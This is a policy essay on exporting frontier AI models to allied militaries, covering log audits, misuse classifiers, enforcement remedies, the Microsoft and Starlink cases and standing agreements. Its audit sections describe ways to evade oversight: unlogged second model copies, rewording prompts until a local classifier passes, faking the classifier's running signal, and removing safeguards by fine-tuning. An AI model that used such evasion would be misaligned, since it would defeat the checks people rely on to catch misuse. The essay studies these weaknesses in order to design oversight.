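Few militaries would let a foreign company or government read a large random sample of their prompts, because the prompts show what a ministry plans and fears. A network-defence team's log is effectively a list of vulnerabilities in its own systems, some of them still unpatched. Even usage volumes can reveal sensitive information, since a headquarters that suddenly triples its use at night may be preparing an operation.

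Counting an ally's missiles reveals much less than auditing its use of an AI model, because the country that sold the missiles already knows roughly how many there are. Even so, several embassy offices told GAO that fighting or limits imposed by the recipient had kept them from visiting sites where sensitive weapons were stored. A Polish general who willingly shows an American officer his Javelin missiles may still have good reasons to keep a war plan from both Washington and OpenAI.

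The exporter has an equally real interest in having the prompts checked, because a recipient that may withhold any prompt it calls secret can hide a forbidden use by classifying it. The arrangements below are meant to let someone check the prompts without giving them to the exporter.

#### Logs that the recipient keeps

The recipient could store complete logs on its own network and show the auditor only a sample, or particular sessions after an incident. The Pentagon accepted a similar arrangement when it let Ukrainian forces count their own weapons. That worked fairly well for inventories, which inspectors can recount if they later reach the depot, but an auditor couldn't recover logs the recipient had deleted.

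The recipient can make tampering detectable by sending the auditor a hash of each day's log. The hash reveals none of the prompts, but a log edited afterwards will no longer match it. After receiving the hash, the auditor should randomly choose which sessions to inspect, so that the recipient cannot prepare a flattering selection.

An unaltered log may still be incomplete. If a unit runs a second copy of the model without logging, that copy's sessions won't appear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes anonymised usage reports for large data centres, and describes a scheme in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work, and the auditor doesn't learn what that work is. The scheme is meant to detect secret training of frontier models. An exporter could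 adapt it to compare the activity of a recipient's chips with the recipient's logs, but a ministry could evade the check by running its second copy on chips the exporter doesn't know about.

#### A joint audit office

Officials from both governments could read the logs together on the recipient's premises and tell the exporter only which terms, if any, the recipient had broken. The recipient would vet the foreign officials and could reject individuals. This lets people judge the logs directly, but the recipient has to trust that the foreign officials won't tell their own intelligence services what they read.

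The military has less reason to worry about auditors who share an office with its unit than the exporter has to worry about their independence. A Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country. Auditors who work beside the unit they audit will feel that pressure at least as strongly. A reporting deadline would help. In one Golden Sentry case, the State Department did not hear of a potential violation until more than a year after officials first identified it, because other offices were still gathering facts.

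#### Checks that report only alerts

A classifier could run inside the recipient's network and send the exporter only alerts, each perhaps just a date and a category. This keeps most of the prompts private and covers every session instead of a sample. But if misuse is rare, the alerts are hard to interpret.

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of misuses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. In the NATO example it would produce about 60,000 alerts a month, of which 54 would be real. The exporter would learn almost nothing from the alerts alone, and an ally might face about 60,000 accusations a month, nearly all of them over harmless work. Someone would still have to read flagged sessions, but far fewer than without the classifier. A random sample of about 3,300 alerts would have a 95% chance of including a real misuse, while a sample of unscreened sessions would have to be about 300,000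 to give the same chance.

That saving depends on the classifier recognising misuse, and it would probably miss a fuel schedule for an illegal invasion. When the classifier runs on the recipient's own hardware, the recipient can try different wordings until one passes, or turn it off. The exporter could require a regular signal that the classifier is running, but a dishonest recipient might keep it running on harmless traffic and send the rest elsewhere.

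#### Independent auditors

An auditor independent of both governments could read the logs. Belfield suggests an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor how states regulate the development of frontier models. Checking military use would be much more intrusive than nuclear inspection, which can rely heavily on measuring material, because inspectors would have to read military plans. A private audit firm could start sooner, but its staff would need the recipient's security clearances, and the recipient might influence it by threatening to hire another firm.

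The recipient's own state auditors may be the most promising choice. The Pentagon's inspector general and GAO are part of the American government, yet both have published findings that embarrassed it. In its Ukraine reports, the inspector general blacked out the number of closely monitored weapons the country had received but published the share that was overdue for inventory. An ally's state auditors could similarly read prompts that no foreigner may see, then tell the exporter how many sessions they had sampled, how they had chosen them and how many broke each rule.

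The exporter would have to judge whether the recipient country's own auditor could really report against the defence ministry. If the recipient has no auditor that independent and will not admit anyone else, the exporter should assume it can't verify limits on secret work and approve only uses it would accept without checking.

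## Enforcing the terms after export

If an audit shows that an artillery brigade has been using the model to rank targets in towns, in breach of the agreed terms, the exporter may be able to do very little. A laboratory can close the brigade's account in minutes if the model runs on the laboratory's own servers, but it cannot recall the weights if it has handed them over.

### How the terms fail

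The last row of the table concerns distillation, which means training a second model on the answers of the first.

| Failure | Ways of delivery that allow it | What the supplier can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared use | All | It can stop further use of a hosted model |
| Re-transfer to another service or state | All; by shared logins if hosted, by copied files otherwise | It can close accounts but not recall files |
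| Access through contractors | All, especially where an integrator runs the software | It can close the contractor's accounts but not recall files |
| Removal of safeguards by fine-tuning | Transferred or published weights; a disconnected installation once someone breaks the seal; a hosted tuning service if the laboratory misses it | It can delete a version it hosts, and no other |
| Theft of weights | All; thieves can also target the laboratory's own servers | Nothing |
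| Distillation | All | It can close accounts, but the copy survives |

A recipient keeps what it gained from a breach even after the breach is stopped. If a laboratory cuts off model access for a cyber unit that has been looking for flaws in a neighbour's power grid, the unit still knows about the flaws it found.

A supplier can reverse the re-transfer of a hosted service by disabling the accounts that changed hands, but it may need a government's help to identify them. For example, Interfax-Ukraine's *Адміністрації Байдена та Трампа раніше просили SpaceX вмикати та вимикати Starlink* relays a Reuters report that the Biden administration gave SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite internet service, intelligence about terminals that middlemen had passed to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. SpaceX then disabled some of them.

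Early in 2026 Russian forces began fitting Starlink terminals to their drones in large numbers. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX cut off any terminal in the country moving faster than 72 km/h, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026). Kyiv also drew up a list of verified terminals, and the rest gradually lost service. Origo's *Mindkét oldalon leállt a Starlink a fronton* (2026) reported that soldiers on both sides lost connections, in Ukraine's case apparently because some units had not registered their terminals. An AI laboratory that closed every account missing from a ministry's list could likewise cut off legitimate users if the ministry kept poor records.

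Contractors can spread a model without meaning any harm. For example, an integrator might fine-tune a model for one army and reuse the result for another, giving the second army a military version that the exporter never reviewed. The laboratory can delete that version if it hosts it, but if the integrator holds the files, the exporter has to rely on the integrator's fear of losing business.

Distillation, or training a copy of a model on its answers, is the hardest failure to prevent under hosted access, because it requires only the answers that the recipient is paying for. A distilled copy takes effort to make and is usually weaker than the original, and the laboratory may notice an odd pattern of requests, whereas a stolen weights file provides the whole model at once. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that attacks of this kind make debates about publishing weights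 futile. But auditing adds to the risk of distillation, since a recipient that keeps complete logs for inspectors also has material for training a copy.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The data included recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters alleged that the unit also used Azure to analyse the calls, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) gives the background to the investigation.

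Microsoft had already investigated that year, after earlier press reports about the Israeli military's use of its products. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

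After the August report, Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, assisted by a technical consultancy, to investigate. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy.

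Those records supported parts of the press reports, including that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, according to WN Hub's *Microsoft has "ceased and disabled" certain services to Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's vice chair and president, credited the journalists with information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

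On 25 September, 50 days after the first report, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by one unit of the ministry. Its cybersecurity services to Israel continued, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). TechYes' *Microsoft block israeli military cloud ai services palestine protests* reports that the protest group No Azure for Apartheid said the "vast majority" of the military contract remained intact. The group wanted Microsoft to end the whole contract, but its claim is consistent with Microsoft's own account.

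The case shows that a supplier will sometimes cut off an ally's military during a war. Microsoft could cut off the services because it hosted them, and the decision was easier because it did not affect the ministry's network defences. The company was also under pressure from its staff. The New Arab reports that a dozen employees had been fired or arrested over protests.

The remedy came late, however. *The Guardian* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. If so, Microsoft mainly prevented the unit from returning.

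### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use both commercial Starlink and Starshield, a military version that runs over the same satellites. On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection when they moved faster than about 160 km/h. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) explains that interceptor drones could not stay connected at the speeds needed to catch fast Russian attack drones. Ukraine's defence ministry reported on 24 October that terminals were again working at more than 400 km/h.

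*Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026) reports that on 12 November President Zelensky said there were new disruptions along more than 700 miles of the front, a claim SpaceX called "false". In late November he said that speeds were back to normal over territory Ukraine held, but not over occupied areas.

#### What caused the slowdown

A fault probably didn't cause the October slowdown. US officials told Axios that the system had malfunctioned, but The Kyiv Independent's *No one's owning up to throttling Ukraine's military Starlink, and that's telling* found no further evidence of this. In a real failure in July 2025, Starlink went down across the whole front at 22:41 and was working again by 1:05, according to Ukraine's drone commander, quoted in Mediafax's *Pana de rețea globală a Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ucrainene*. In October, by contrast, speeds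 stayed capped near one level for days, which suggests that somebody chose the limit.

Musk later admitted that SpaceX had throttled commercial Starlink, and accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of service, which Ukraine denied. He said the US government controlled any changes to Starshield, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026).

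Officials still dispute who ordered the Starshield limit. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, but this does not rule out an order from his staff.

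The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Musk ordered the Starlink slowdown, but they disagreed about whether he had discussed it with Trump first (Hindustan Times, *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*). Reuters could not immediately verify their account (Shah, 2026, *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports*). According to CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*, Musk had asked officials beforehand about the president's thinking. Both versions of the Journal's account could be partly true if Musk acted on what somebody in the White House told him. He had also restricted Starlink in parts of Ukraine in 2022, which surprised the Biden White House.

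Investigators have not settled who authorised SpaceX's limits on Starlink in Ukraine or what contract allowed them. The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate the disruptions and called them a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). A letter to Musk published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) complained that SpaceX had not explained either point. SpaceX's reply to a separate Senate inquiry left key questions open, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026). On 1 December NATO said it still could not tell who was making the decisions.

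#### What follows for models

Someone on the supplying side almost certainly restricted a military service in wartime without warning Ukraine or identifying a breach, so Ukraine had nothing it could correct. It reasonably suspected political pressure, because Washington wanted it to stop attacking Russian refineries. If the cap was meant to stop those attacks, it was badly chosen. *Ukraine accuses SpaceX of crippling drone missions as ties with US worsen* (2026) reports that the drones attacking Russia's oil industry do not use Starlink. The cap mainly hampered air defence and strikes over Ukrainian territory.

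Poland pays for Ukraine's Starlink subscriptions, but paying did not give it control of the service either. Its foreign minister could only complain on social media. The status of the US government's Starshield contract is in dispute. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Musk that the government buys Starshield under a contract and that SpaceX may not change the service unilaterally. Twelve days later, according to Voice of America's *Рубіо*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the Starshield contracts were not final and the system was not yet in operation.

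Himes has a remedy that Ukraine lacks. Congress could withhold money for SpaceX's government systems until the company answers, but it has not done so (Mollman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*).

A defence ministry with hosted access to a frontier model would face the same uncertainty, since it might not know whether the laboratory or its government had caused a sudden slowdown. An exporter that wants others to see a cut-off as enforcement should name the breach and the person who ordered the cut-off before it acts, unless waiting would lead to deaths.

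### Remedies in order of force

| Remedy | Who can use it | Effect on a disconnected installation | Likely use against an ally at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Laboratory or exporting government | The same as elsewhere, if the supplier learns of the breach | Very likely, in private |
| Narrower permissions | Laboratory or cloud host | None unless the recipient applies them | Likely for a single unit or task |
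| Withheld updates | Laboratory; exporting government by order | Real but slow | Likely, because the supplier can call it a delay |
| Suspension | Laboratory or cloud host; exporting government by order | None without a built-in expiry | Possible, as with Starlink |
| Revocation | The same parties as for suspension | The supplier can demand deletion but cannot confirm it | Possible for one unit, unlikely for a whole army |
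| Penalties | Courts and the exporting government | Strong against contractors, weak against armies | Likely against a company only |
| Loss of other arms supplies | Exporting government | Strong | Rare, but the United States has done it |

A warning is easy to issue, and it may be enough if a junior officer broke the terms without the ministry's knowledge. If the ministry itself ordered the forbidden use, a warning works only if the ministry expects harsher measures to follow.

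Narrowing permissions is usually the best next step under hosted access. For example, a laboratory could move a cyber unit from OpenAI's Daybreak Red to Daybreak Blue, where the unit could still review code but would get far less help with building attacks. Microsoft's decision narrowed permissions for the ministry as a whole, but amounted to revocation for the unit involved.

Withholding updates is the main technical remedy against a disconnected installation, but the recipient can limit the damage by switching to an open model. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated in May, a ministry that switches loses only that much progress, plus the cost of switching. The supplier should still send security fixes, because a hostile intelligence service could steal the weights from an unpatched server, which would hurt the exporter as much as the ally.

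Suspension differs from revocation mainly in that the recipient can expect to get the model back. This gives the recipient a reason to cooperate with an investigation, so suspension should normally come first. Once the weights are on the recipient's premises, the exporter can do little to enforce a revocation.

Penalties are a poor way to make a foreign military follow the terms. American law generally lets a company sue a foreign state over a commercial contract, but it protects military property from seizure, so the company might win and collect nothing. Contractors are easier to punish. The Commerce Department can fine a company for breaking export rules or cut it off from American technology, and an integrator that serves many governments could lose most of its business.

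The exporting government can also withhold other arms, and this works no matter how it delivered the model. In 1982 the Reagan administration began a six-year ban on supplying Israel with cluster munitions because of their use in populated parts of Lebanon. In 2024 the Biden administration held back a shipment of heavy bombs from Israel during the war in Gaza, and in March 2025 the Trump administration briefly paused military aid to Ukraine.

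The United States sometimes withholds arms from a partner at war, although the pauses of 2024 and 2025 were more about policy than about broken terms. But few governments would stop sending air-defence missiles because a logistics office had misused a model, and a recipient that knows this can ignore the threat of a cutoff for anything short of grave abuse.

### Expiring licences and weights tied to hardware

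A supplier can try to build a remedy into a disconnected installation before delivery. With an expiring licence, the software checks a signed file containing an end date and stops working after that date unless someone has brought a new file to the site.

The length of the licence determines how quickly the supplier can respond to a breach. If the supplier discovers a breach at a random point during a 90-day licence, the model keeps running for another 45 days on average, and for 90 at most. A 30-day licence cuts the average to 15 days but requires about 12 renewals a year instead of four. A ship at sea or a besieged headquarters might miss a renewal, so a military customer would want a grace period, which lengthens the delay again.

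An expiring licence also lets the exporter end access by simply not renewing it, whereas normally somebody must sign and defend an order to do so. This makes it easier to cut off an ally at war, and gives the ally more reason to refuse the arrangement.

Software companies have used expiring licences for decades, so the technology is mature. But an expiry date alone offers little security, because a recipient that can read the weights can run them with other software that doesn't check the date. The supplier therefore has to encrypt the weights and keep the key from the recipient.

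Hardware binding is meant to do this. The weights stay encrypted on disk, and the machine receives the key only after its chips have proved, with a digital signature, that they are genuine and running approved software. Cloud companies already rent out AI chips with this feature, called confidential computing. In April 2025 Google and Nvidia announced that Gemini would run on customers' premises, using Nvidia chips that support it. It is unclear whether NATO's installation in Poland uses confidential computing.

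Confidential computing mainly protects against hostile software and dishonest cloud staff, but a defence ministry has the machine in its own building and can take it apart. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD processors that support confidential computing, using physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. Manufacturers generally do not promise to stop physical attacks. Tamper-resistant cases and seals would help, but there is no good public evidence that any of these protections would stop a determined state.

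Researchers have also proposed chips that need a fresh licence after a set amount of computation. This would avoid relying on a clock that the recipient could turn back, and would limit heavy use of a stolen model on those chips. But it requires changes to the hardware and would not affect chips that armies already own. In 2026 an exporter can reasonably use expiry and hardware binding to stop careless copying and make theft harder, but it should not rely on these measures to justify approving a recipient it would otherwise refuse.

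### Openly published weights

A company that publishes a model's weights has almost no way to enforce its terms of use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. They had fine-tuned the model to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised.

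Meta could do little else, because it had no account to close and the researchers did not depend on it for updates. It could have ended their licence, but the model files would have kept working, and no court was likely to make the Chinese army delete them. Meta could stop publishing new versions, but that would also deny them to every user who had followed the terms.

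## Standing agreements or case-by-case decisions: the argument

A laboratory that hosts a model can cut off an army that breaks the terms. It can also cut off an army that has kept them, which gives a defence ministry a good reason not to depend on the model. A standing agreement would try to remove that reason by fixing in advance the rules for models, recipients, audits and uses. The argument for having one runs as follows:

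1. A military will not build a model into its work unless it can count on access.
2. Case-by-case approval cannot give it that assurance.
3. A standing agreement can.
4. The assurance is worth more than the discretion that the exporting government gives up.

### How much assurance a military needs

Taken literally, the first claim is false. NATO was using OpenAI's models heavily in November 2026, five months after the US government had cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Neither NATO nor OpenAI had announced any guarantee of continued access.

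But if NATO's analysts lost access to the models for two weeks, they would only review code more slowly. The same loss would be far more serious for an air-defence unit that relied on a model.

Suppose a unit gains b a month from a model, would lose L if its access were suddenly cut off, and faces a probability q of a cut-off in any month. Relying on the model is worthwhile only if b is greater than qL, so q must be below b/L. To use invented figures, a code-review team might lose the equivalent of two months' benefit in a cut-off, so the model is worth using if q is below 50%. An air-defence battery that has retrained its crews around the model and let their older skills lapse might lose 50 months' benefit, so a risk of 2% a month would cancel the gain. A military could therefore sensibly accept revocable access for one job and refuse it for another.

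A more defensible version of the claim is therefore that a military will not let itself *need* a model that it cannot count on.

### What allies said and did after June

Many European politicians treated the June cut-off as a warning about dependence. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that it "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to an article from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report. Nolan (2026) collected similar reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament,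 wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Britain.

Few of them spoke about armed forces. One who did was Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who called the models used in drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security "the fundamental fault line for who wins and who loses in warfare".

These statements are fairly weak evidence of what militaries will do. The Commission had published its plan for technological sovereignty nine days before the cut-off, so Regnier was defending an existing policy. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have built much on them. The way Washington acted probably alarmed allies more than the loss of the models did.

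NATO leaders were due to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Commerce lifted the controls. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described European allies as frustrated with Washington's policy changes. They were demanding access to American models while building their own defence AI. But the official programme was expected to barely mention the subject, perhaps because defence ministers had more urgent worries or because nobody wanted another quarrel with Trump.

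#### France

The French armed forces have made a lot of progress towards having their own supplier, but they started well before June. Their ministry announced a cooperation agreement with Mistral, France's leading AI company, in March 2025. The ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral on 16 December 2025, which runs for three years, according to the defence news site Army Recognition. CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* reports that Mistral's products will run on French infrastructure and that the company will fine-tune models on defence data.

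A framework agreement lets units order products, but it is not evidence that they use them. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (April 2026) described joint research on subjects such as robotics and embedded systems, and work to industrialise "key products", but gave no number of users.

GenIAl is the French military system that clearly has many users. It offers a chatbot, translation and summaries on the ministry's own network, and LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* reports that it passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025. It runs on open-weight models, so no supplier can switch it off. Neither the ministry nor Mistral has said whether Mistral's proprietary models will be added to it.

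Other French projects are at an earlier stage or in difficulty. France failed to get EU money for Arcadia, a military command-and-control programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, because the project was deemed too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the French arms procurement agency is reviewing its contract clauses so it can require open architectures. This should make it easier to replace AI suppliers, including French ones. In November Airbus extended its cooperation with Mistral from aviation to cybersecurity (La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026)).

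#### South Korea and Britain

The cut-off seems to have had a more direct effect in South Korea. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fears over access to foreign models sped up Seoul's effort to build its own model for cybersecurity. On 20 July the science minister said that the government planned to launch one that year for the public sector in general (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). But two Korean companies, Naver and NC AI, were already courting the armed forces with domestic models before Commerce sent its letter, as *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026) reported about a day earlier.

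Reflection AI's project in South Korea is weaker evidence than it may sound. In March 2026 the American start-up and Shinsegae, a Korean retail group, signed a memorandum of understanding for a 250-megawatt data centre, which is supposed to run Reflection's open-weight models for companies and government agencies. Their announcement, *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory* (2026), names no military user. *Nvidia-Backed Startup Plans Billion-Dollar AI Fortress in South Korea* (Curry, 2026) notes that Reflection had not yet published a model at the time. The Trump administration presented the deal as a success for its AI export programme, according to TAG24's *Trump administration touts South Korea data center deal as win*. If the project works, Korea will gain control by holding the weights but will still have an American supplier.

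In Britain, a group of companies that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI.

None of these cases involves a military that dropped an American model because of the June cut-off, and several of the projects began before it. Allies also kept moving closer to Washington. Axios reports that the EU and several European governments signed on to Pax Silica in late June, while the controls were still in force. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with the American ecosystem where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from that policy, but his description fits the French and Korean projects well.

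### Whether case-by-case approval can give assurance

The EU's dealings over Mythos during about seven weeks show how little a recipient could plan in 2026. In May the EU was shut out, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). In early June it negotiated access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The directive switched the model off days later, and on 1 July the Commission was again hoping for access.

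Officials could make case-by-case decisions more predictable without any agreement. If they published their reasons and treated similar applicants alike, an ally could learn the rules from past cases. In 2026 they published no reasons. Case-by-case approval as practised could not give allies assurance, though it might give some if officials made these changes.

A recipient can also protect itself by using several laboratories. The EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber when it lacked Mythos. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, announced Korean access to the same model in Seoul in May. He promoted OpenAI's approach as "more broadly available" than Anthropic's because OpenAI had the computing capacity to support it (The Korea Herald's *OpenAI brings GPT-5.5-Cyber to Korea in security push*).

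Buying from two American laboratories protects a ministry less than it seems to, because one order from Washington could cut off both. If each laboratory had a 10% chance of cutting off the ministry in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing both would be 1%. If the danger is a single order that covers both, the chance of losing both stays at 10%. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and an open-weight model as a fallback. The other main producing country is China, which most allied armies would rule out, so in practice they would rely on the open-weight model.

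The fallback has to be ready before the cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally, with enough hardware to run them, because a government could also close the channels that distribute open models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national facility for running such models at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which many defence ministries could afford. A ministry that does this doesn't have to rely on anyone's promise, but it is assured only of a weaker model.

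### Whether a standing agreement can do better

One objection to standing agreements is that the government that makes them can also break them. When Commerce lifted the June controls, it kept the power to withdraw access again, and it could also withdraw access from a recipient with an agreement. The AI Diffusion Rule contained published terms for eighteen favoured partners, and the next administration abandoned it within four months.

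Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because "assurances are never fully credible". They think the problem is worse for AI, since the models belong to private firms with duties to shareholders and creditors.

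Yet they also recommend that allies seek standing assurances, including published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies. This is consistent because a promise can be useful without being fully credible. European armies still use GPS, and allies have bought American fighters for decades under terms that let Washington cancel the sale when its national interest requires, though partly because they had few alternatives as good.

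How much an agreement would help depends on the kind of cut-off. In June allied armies lost access because the order covered all foreigners. Nobody seems to have decided that the German air force should not have Fable. If an agreement had exempted named allied accounts, an official would have had to cut them off deliberately. Such exemptions are practical, because the letter of 26 June already made one for Anthropic's own foreign employees and a laboratory can easily identify a vetted ministry's accounts.

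An agreement would give much less protection against a deliberate decision to put pressure on an ally, but it could still reduce the damage by requiring notice. If three months' warning let the air-defence battery retrain its crews, and so reduced the harm from losing the model from 50 months' benefit to 10, the battery could tolerate a monthly risk of almost 10% instead of 2%. But a government that wanted to apply pressure might call the situation an emergency and give no notice. Every other ally with the same agreement would see it break its word, which would deter it somewhat, but not reliably enough for an ally to depend on in a war.

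Besides a promise, the recipient could ask for the "fallback purchase rights" that Woodward and Rogoyski suggest. These could mean the right to install an older model on the recipient's own premises if hosted access ends. The exporter would lose control of that copy, which is easier to accept if open models are nearly as capable.

The laboratory would also have to be a party to a standing agreement. Anthropic excluded the EU in May, and the White House's reported objection in April was about a shortage of computing power. A promise from Washington not to interfere would not have solved either problem.

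### Whether it is worth giving up discretion

Officials have good reason to avoid fixed criteria, because they would be writing them for models nobody has tested. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 by November, according to Asianet Newsable's *NATO Leverages OpenAI Tools to Strengthen Global Cybersecurity Networks*, so an agreement that named its best model of July would have been out of date within months. The German Marshall Fund considers multilateral export regimes "structurally incapable" of keeping up, because they update their lists slowly and decide by consensus. It concludes that a smaller group of allies should agree on common standards, but one could equally conclude that Washington should keep deciding alone.

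The agreement could instead protect only the models an ally already uses. Washington would promise not to withdraw those models except in an emergency, but could still delay new ones. A delay would disadvantage the ally, as it did when Washington asked laboratories to hold back their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute, but unlike a withdrawal, it would not take away a model that units had reorganised their work around.

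This only partly answers the objection. Someone may find a new jailbreak for an old model, or the exporter may learn that a hostile intelligence service has broken into the recipient's network. Chicago Policy Review accepts that revocation should remain available as an emergency safeguard, but objects to using it as routine leverage. The officials who wrote the June letter probably thought they were facing an emergency, so the protection a standing agreement offered would depend heavily on how it defined one.

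Case-by-case decisions can also help the recipient, because officials can approve access faster than governments can negotiate an agreement. Officials could also decide that Ukraine's need justified the risk, even if its networks failed to meet fixed security standards.

#### Uncertainty as leverage

An ally that knows the terms can meet them and otherwise do as it likes. If its access depends on goodwill, it has to consider how Washington will react to its other decisions, from buying Chinese equipment to regulating American companies. Chicago Policy Review argues that hosted models give the United States this kind of continuing influence, but that this influence lasts only while American models are clearly better and allies find the terms credible.

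Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. The evidence from 2026 supports the first claim better than the second. The EU was asking for Mythos again the day after the controls ended. Reducing dependence on American frontier models is also very hard. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. A cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

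Allies can stop using American models much more easily for routine work, where GenIAl already serves 100,000 people with open models. Washington would therefore lose leverage first over translation and staff work, and last over advanced cyber defence. But using its leverage over cyber defence hurts the United States most, because weaker allied networks endanger its own. Within a week of the June directive, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

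Washington can also use its leverage to get better terms in an agreement. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Chicago Policy Review proposes asking allies with access to the best models for common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on end users and limits on onward transfer. Written commitments to these terms would be more dependable than an ally's wish to please the exporter. But there are limits to what an exporter could ask for. Regnier said of the EU's talks with Washington that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

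### Who gains, and who has argued for what

| Party | What it would gain from a standing agreement | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting government | Audit rights, limits on re-transfer and allies that rely more on its models | The option of using access as a bargaining chip |
| Laboratory | Customers that can plan for years; a common standard to cite when officials press it | Some freedom to choose customers; computing power it would have to reserve |
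| Recipient with alternatives, such as France | Frontier models for work it would not otherwise risk on them | Secrecy, to the extent that it admits auditors; some of the case for funding a national supplier |
| Recipient with few alternatives, such as Estonia | Protection it could not obtain by bargaining alone | Secrecy, on terms that larger states probably wrote |
| Ally left out | Published criteria that it could try to meet | The chance of a quiet exception |

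AI companies have mixed interests. RUSI points out that without a common standard, each company has to bargain with Washington alone, and one in Anthropic's position has little power to refuse. But RUSI also notes that a company can profit from being a trusted partner of the US government, so a company in Washington's favour may prefer informal arrangements. In public, at least, the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called at the G7 summit in June for an American-led coalition with binding rules, including rules on access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund.

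A laboratory could also promise to go to court if a government orders it to suspend a customer's service. RUSI mentions that Microsoft has made this pledge for its cloud services in Europe. Such a pledge would make an agreement more credible, but the customer might be without the service until a judge ruled. In June, Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied the same evening.

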